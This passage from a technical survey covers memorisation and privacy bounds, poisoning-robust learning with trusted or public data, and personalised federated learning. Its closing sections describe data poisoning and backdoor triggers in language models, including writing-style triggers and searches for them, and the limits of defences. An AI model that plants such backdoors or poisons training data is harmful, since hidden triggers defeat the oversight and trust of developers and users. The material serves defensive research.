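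These results support the memorisation theorems' prediction that privacy makes rare facts hard to learn. They also show how loose the bounds can be. With 10,000 equally likely answers and ε = 13, Feldman's argument allows a private learner to fit a singleton up to 98% of the time, but DP-SGD failed on facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. The experiment tested only five facts at each frequency. Private training works much better with very large batches, so a better method might close part of this gap without weakening the guarantee.

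### How much a model can memorise

The memorisation theorems show that some accurate models must retain a minimum amount of information about their training data, and recent experiments have measured the maximum that a model can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

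Across hundreds of language models trained with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a billion parameters.

Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter with an earlier estimate of 2 bits, from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data method in 96 training runs with a different family of models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Its models were tiny, and the smallest held only about 4,900 bits.

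*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured memorization in adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model. Adapters memorized up to 2 bits per parameter for one model, but some runs gave zero because the dataset was too large for the adapter to learn any sequence fully in the time allowed. These measurements are therefore lower limits on adapter capacity. In experiments on whole models, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of bits per parameter depends on the model, the data and the length of training.

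Even at the highest figure, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter can hold only about 0.18 bits per token. A random token from VaultGemma's vocabulary of 256,000 carries 18 bits, so the model could store about 1% of its training set if the tokens were random. Real text is more predictable and takes less space. The theorems require memorisation only of rare examples, and a model could still memorise a great deal about those.

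On larger datasets, Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full. After that, they memorise less of particular examples as they start to learn general patterns. This is broadly what we would expect from Feldman and colleagues' trade-off between memorisation and the number of examples. But measuring capacity cannot confirm the lower bounds, because capacity is how much a model can memorise, while the theorems concern how much an accurate model must memorise.

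### How much text comes back out

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also tested how much training text the Gemma models reproduce, using about a million passages. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with at most 10% of the text changed. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages, while VaultGemma reproduced none.

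For a passage that occurs in only one sequence, the guarantee almost ensures this result. A model that had never seen an unpredictable passage would have practically no chance of producing it, and with ε = 2, training on the sequence can make any output at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny δ. The test is more informative about repeated text, where the guarantee is much weaker. Zero matches in a million attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million, or nearly 40,000 passages in a training set of 13 billion sequences.

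The non-private models leaked text and were more accurate than the private ones, which fits the predicted conflict. The differences among the non-private models fit it less well. The newer Gemma models reproduced less of their training data than the older ones, yet in Ramesh and colleagues' tests Gemma 3 was about as accurate on AI and science topics as older Gemma models with twice as many parameters. Developers can evidently reduce verbatim copying without a matching loss of accuracy. This does not contradict the memorisation theorems, which apply to information memorised in any form, not only verbatim text.

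A test for near-copies also misses secrets that appear on several pages in different words. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma can generally provide a fact that appears in many training sequences.

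## How trusted data, public data and personal models change the bounds

Each lower bound depends on something the learner lacks. The learner cannot determine which users are honest, how honest data vary, or what triggers a backdoor, and it usually has to fit one model to all users. CafCor shows how much one additional resource, secrets shared between users, can change a bound. Developers can also pay people to verify examples, use data that need no privacy protection, or give each user a separate model.

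### What trusted examples can settle

In the two-scenario proof for poisoned averages, 90 users send −Δu, ten send +Δu, and the program cannot determine whether the ten are corrupted. Data from verified users can show which scenario is true. If the ten are honest, one in nine honest users sends +Δu, so a random sample of 26 verified people from the same population has a 95% chance of including at least one who sends +Δu.

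Evenly split groups are much harder. In the earlier example with 500 users on each side and one of the thousand corrupted, the honest share at +Δu is either 49.95% or 50.05%, and telling these apart takes on the order of a million verified people. A sample that large would give the honest average about as accurately without the unverified data.

Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, prove a general version of this for sources with different known rates of corruption. If all examples come from the same distribution and lie within a radius Δ, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee is of order

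Δ² · min over t of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of examples whose probability of corruption is at most t. With k trusted examples and a much larger set of which a share η is corrupted, this is roughly the smaller of Δ²/k and η²Δ². The trusted examples lower the floor only if there are more than about 1/η² of them, which means 100 at 10% corruption and a million at 0.1%. At that point the developer can discard everything else, because combining the two sets improves the guarantee by at most a constant factor.

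### When most of the data are fake

Trusted examples help far more when honest data vary only a little in any one direction. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced semi-verified learning, in which the learner receives a large dataset and a few verified examples from the honest distribution. Only a share h = 1 − η of the large dataset is honest, and h may be far below one half.

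Suppose half of the data are real and the other half are an exact copy shifted far to one side. A learner can find the centre of each half but can't tell from the dataset which half is real. With one verified example near one of the centres, it can choose the correct one.

The general method works the same way. The learner first produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and then uses the verified examples to choose. Charikar and colleagues expect about log(m) verified examples to be enough for m candidates. For averages, the list has on the order of 1/h candidates, and the best of them has an error of order

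σ · √(log(2/h)/h),

where σ is the largest standard deviation of honest data in any direction.

If 10% of the data are honest and there are a million coordinates, this error is about 5.5σ, ignoring constants. A single verified vector typically lies 1,000σ from the mean, so it is a poor estimate by itself. But to compare two candidates, the learner needs only the vector's position along the line between them, where it varies by about σ. A few verified vectors are therefore enough to choose among the candidates. Without the other data, the learner would have to average about 33,000 verified vectors to reach the same accuracy.

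High accuracy is possible, but only with longer lists. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) prove that for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, about log²(1/h)/α⁴ verified examples are enough for an error of α, regardless of the number of coordinates. With 25% honest data (h = 0.25) and α = 0.1, this is about 19,000 examples. With a million coordinates, a learner using only verified data would need 100 million. However, their algorithm also needs an enormous amount of unverified data, including a term of about 10¹¹⁵² examples in this case, ignoring constants, so the result mainly shows what is possible in principle.

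### The errors that a small verified set misses

Meister and Valiant (2017) apply semi-verified learning to yes-or-no questions in *A Data Prism*. Each reviewer judges r randomly chosen items out of n, and the learner also receives the correct answers for a few random items. If honest reviewers make no mistakes, the learner can recover nearly all the answers as long as the share of honest reviewers exceeds 1/2ʳ, so one in a thousand is enough when each reviewer judges ten items.

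The threshold is one in 1,024 because ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns. If at most that fraction of reviewers is honest, the others can make every pattern equally common, and the reviews then contain no information. Above the threshold, the correct pattern always appears in more than one in 1,024 reviews, so the learner can rule out some of the others. However, the proof needs on the order of nʳ reviewers when there are n items and each reviewer rates r of them. For 1,000 items and two ratings per reviewer, that is about a million reviewers.

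The number of verified answers does not grow with n, but it grows as the permitted share of errors shrinks. Meister and Valiant give an example that shows why some errors remain. Suppose the reviews establish only that at most one item is false, and not which one. If one of 1,000 items is false, a set of 100 verified answers has a 90% chance of missing it.

Rare facts in training data pose the same problem. If one example in ten million states a fact, a verified set of a million examples has only about a 10% chance of including it. A learner can therefore use the verified set to identify which of two large groups is honest and still fail to correct a single false claim about an obscure product.

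### Certifying the people who supply data

A developer could also verify people instead of examples. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for proof of personhood, a system that would give every human being one unique digital identifier. Some proposals rely on a web of trust, in which people vouch for each other. Suppose a million honest people use a service and an attacker employs 1,000 more. Without identity checks, those employees could create 1.5 million accounts, more than the honest users have. If each person could have only one account, the attacker would control about 0.1% of all accounts.

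Such checks are becoming more important. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that generative AI makes it much easier to run fake accounts and fabricate activity, so poisoners may soon no longer be a minority. If that happens, robust averaging rules guarantee nothing without trusted data or some other way to choose between groups.

Identity checks would also make user-level privacy more practical, because a developer would know which data came from the same person. But they lower only the corrupted share η, so the differences between honest users and the floor those differences cause would remain.

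Checks also do nothing about harmful text from real people. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that disinformation campaigns influence what authentic users write, for example by liking and sharing posts that suit the campaign. Even expert sources can be harmful, as when the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental illness. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore want both certified contributors and public datasets of human judgements about what a model should repeat.

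The loss of accuracy comes from the data a developer excludes. Suppose 10,000 certified accounts have a corruption rate of 0.1% and a million ordinary accounts have a rate of 10%. By Chaudhuri and colleagues' formula, using only the certified accounts gives an error of about 0.01Δ, while using all the accounts gives about 0.1Δ. Discarding 99% of the accounts therefore gives a better estimate of the average, but it also discards every fact that only uncertified people wrote about. The formula omits this loss because it assumes that all honest data come from the same distribution.

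### What public data reveal

Privacy noise must be large enough to hide any value a person might plausibly have, so a narrower plausible range requires less noise. Suppose 10,000 private values have a standard deviation of 1, and their mean could be anywhere between minus one million and one million. At ε = 1, a simple private average needs noise of about 200. One public value from the same distribution is almost certainly within 3 of the mean, and nearly all the private values are within 4 of it. The program can therefore limit the private values to within 7 of the public one, moving any outside that range to its nearest edge, which reduces the noise to about 0.0014.

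More sophisticated private methods can find the range without public data. According to *Private Estimation with Public Data* (2022), the number of samples they need under pure differential privacy must grow with the logarithm of the possible range, while approximate differential privacy (δ > 0) can avoid this growth for a single Gaussian variable. The paper also shows that adding a small number of public examples makes it possible to learn Gaussians with no limit on their range, and that this number does not depend on the accuracy required.

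Public data can also reveal the directions in which users' vectors vary. Without that information, the privacy error again depends on the number of parameters. If the vectors vary in a million of a trillion directions, about a million public vectors are enough to find them. But the bound for unknown covariance is most serious when there are more important directions than users. Each public vector reveals at most one new direction, so in that case a developer would need more public vectors than private users.

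For some problems, a little public data hardly helps. *Private Estimation with Public Data* cites a result on classifiers that must work for every data distribution. Roughly, if a class of such classifiers can be learned privately with far fewer than 1/α public examples, where α is the permitted error, it can also be learned privately with none.

The public data must also resemble the private data. If the public value in the example came from a group whose mean was 50 higher, the program would move nearly every private value, and the average would be wrong by about 43. On a smaller scale, the program also moves the values of an unusual minority within the private data towards everyone else's.

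A developer without public data may still find people who accept weaker privacy. Dong and Ge (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Gaussian Mean Estimation under Personalized Differential Privacy*, prove that when N people have budgets ε₁ ≤ ε₂ ≤ … ≤ 1, the best error for a single number is, up to logarithms, σ divided by the smallest value of

ε₁ + … + εₖ + √(N − k)

over all k from 1 to N. With 1,000 people at ε = 0.01, the error is about 0.1σ. If half of them accept ε = 0.045, it falls to about 0.036σ, close to the sampling error of 0.032σ. Loosening their budgets further does not help. The improvement relies on everyone having the same distribution, since it comes from giving less weight to people who keep strict privacy. If those people differ from the rest, the average will represent them less well.

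### The dispute over public pretraining

Developers most often use public data by training a model on web text without privacy protection and then fine-tuning it on sensitive data with DP-SGD. The first stage teaches the model grammar and common facts, so it has less to learn from the sensitive data.

Pretraining on public text reduces the harm that private training does to learning rare facts, but does not remove it. In the experiment with invented facts, the pretrained GPT-2 did better than the version trained from scratch, but under private training it still learned only facts that appeared many times. A model is therefore likely to miss a rare fact in the sensitive data unless the public text also contains it.

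A 2022 paper concluded that large language models "can be strong differentially private learners". El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that only the fine-tuning was private. If a hospital fine-tunes a model this way on patients' notes, the guarantee covers the notes but not a patient's address on a web page used for pretraining.

Private fine-tuning on medical notes is valuable even if the underlying model has memorised web pages. But the privacy guarantee covers only the notes, so calling the resulting model private is misleading when many of the people behind those pages never agreed to their use. Attackers can also poison public text, and a privacy guarantee for fine-tuning does not limit what they can plant during pretraining.

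### Personal models

Giving each user a separate model can remove some of the conflict between users. A personal model can complete the tennis sentence with its user's favourite player, so nobody has to recover an average over honest users. But one person provides far less data than a million people.

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, analyse a compromise in which each honest user i minimises

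(1 − λ) · Lᵢ(θ) + λ · L̄(θ),

where L̄ is the average loss of all honest users. At λ = 0 each user learns alone, and at λ = 1 all users want the same model. The training program cannot compute L̄ exactly because it cannot identify the attackers, so it combines users' gradients with a robust rule.

The simplest case is a user who wants to estimate their own long-run mean from m examples. Let s = σ²/m be the squared error of using only those examples, b the distance between the user's true mean and the honest average, and G² the spread of honest users' true means. With many users, the upper bound on the error is lowest when

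λ = s / ((1 + κ)s + b² + κG²),

where κ is the measure of a robust rule's error used earlier. Collaboration is worth more when a user has little data, and less when users differ or attackers are numerous.

Allouah and colleagues simulated 600 users with 20 examples each, σ = 15 and a standard deviation of 2 between users' means. For these values, the formula gives λ = 0.74 without attackers, 0.59 with 100 and 0.49 with 150. With 150 attackers, the best λ halved the error compared with learning alone. With 2,000 examples per user and 100 attackers, λ would be only 0.02.

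For classifiers with convex losses, they derive the approximation

λ ≈ (√(v/m) − Φ) / ((f/N) · G²),

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here v measures the variety of rules the classifier can learn, and Φ is the most by which any model's loss on one user's distribution can differ from its average over all honest users. Suppose v = 100, Φ = 0.05, G² = 1 and 10% of users are corrupted. With 10,000 examples per user, λ is about 0.5. With 100,000, the user should learn alone.

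In experiments with 20 users on phishing detection and handwritten digits, fully shared training fell below 50% accuracy when nine users were attackers. With three or six attackers and little data per user, an intermediate λ often worked best.

Personalisation gives the least protection on subjects a user has never written about. If the user's own loss does not depend on the parameters that encode a rare fact, only the shared term determines those parameters, and any λ above zero leads to the same poisoned answer. At λ = 0 the user's model avoids the poison but learns nothing about the subject. Training one model for each group of similar users lets an attacker concentrate accounts in a single group, if the accounts can join it. An attacker's 1,000 accounts would be 0.1% of a million users but 20% of a group of 5,000.

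### Sharing only what users have in common

Another approach divides the model instead of mixing losses. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) train a shared representation that turns inputs into features, and a small personal "head" for each user that turns those features into answers. Only the shared part goes through a robust averaging rule.

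Once each head fits its user, honest users no longer pull the shared part in permanently different directions. After many rounds, the bound on the average squared gradient is of order

κσ² · (d_rep/(m(N − f)) + d_head/m),

up to logarithms, where d_rep and d_head are the numbers of parameters in the shared part and in one head, m is the number of examples per user in each batch, and σ² is the label noise. There is no G² term, so with enough data the error can become arbitrarily small despite the attackers. This extends the earlier finding that poisoning leaves no permanent error when one model suits every honest user, because now only the features have to suit everyone.

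The theorem assumes that such features exist and that each user's answers are a linear function of them, plus noise. It also requires enough data per user, a robust rule with small enough κ, and honest users whose heads together depend on every part of the representation. A feature that only one user in a million needs barely satisfies this last condition, so the guarantee for that feature is very weak. Rare knowledge must come either from a user's own few examples or from a shared part that few honest users help to train.

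Some companies already let customers personalise a language model by training small adapters on their own documents. A position paper by Allouah and colleagues describes services that check these adapters against a trusted reference set before using them. A million adapters of 10 megabytes each take up 10 terabytes, and the checks add seconds to every update. The checks are also unlikely to catch a false answer to a question that is not in the reference set.

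### Learning the attacker's trigger

A defender against backdoors needs a different kind of trusted data. If the trigger is a single phrase, blocking that phrase is enough. But the trigger can also be a writing style or a pattern of words. An attacker can then produce new triggers faster than anyone can block them, so the defender has to find the rule that decides which inputs set off the backdoor.

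*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot make this rule much harder to learn than it was to install. In the theorem's setting, the poisoned model learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many examples, labelled as triggers or non-triggers, can repeat the training and obtain an equally accurate copy. Poisoning also cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

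Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the number at a single secret position determined whether an input was a trigger. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models classified 86–94% of new inputs correctly, and the defender's models 85–93%. When the rule instead depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both sets of models did no better than guessing. They had partly memorised their training labels but had not learned a rule that worked on new inputs.

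The proof assumes that the model learns the rule only from the labels of poisoned data, and that the training inputs come from the distribution on which the backdoor must work. It does not cover an attacker who can alter the weights directly or encode a secret by choosing inputs from a different distribution. The defender must have full access to the model, know the training procedure, and have representative labelled triggers.

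Getting those triggers is the main obstacle, because honest text may not contain any. Kaneko also tried a method that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers and labels them by the model's response. This worked well when the backdoor required only one or two particular strings. When it required ten strings together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

A copy of the rule does not remove the backdoor, and using it as a filter can block ordinary inputs. For a trigger based on writing style, the defender's copy was right 80% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of triggers and ordinary inputs. If its errors were split evenly between the two, a filter would block one ordinary input in five. People who naturally write in the attacker's chosen style would probably be blocked most often.
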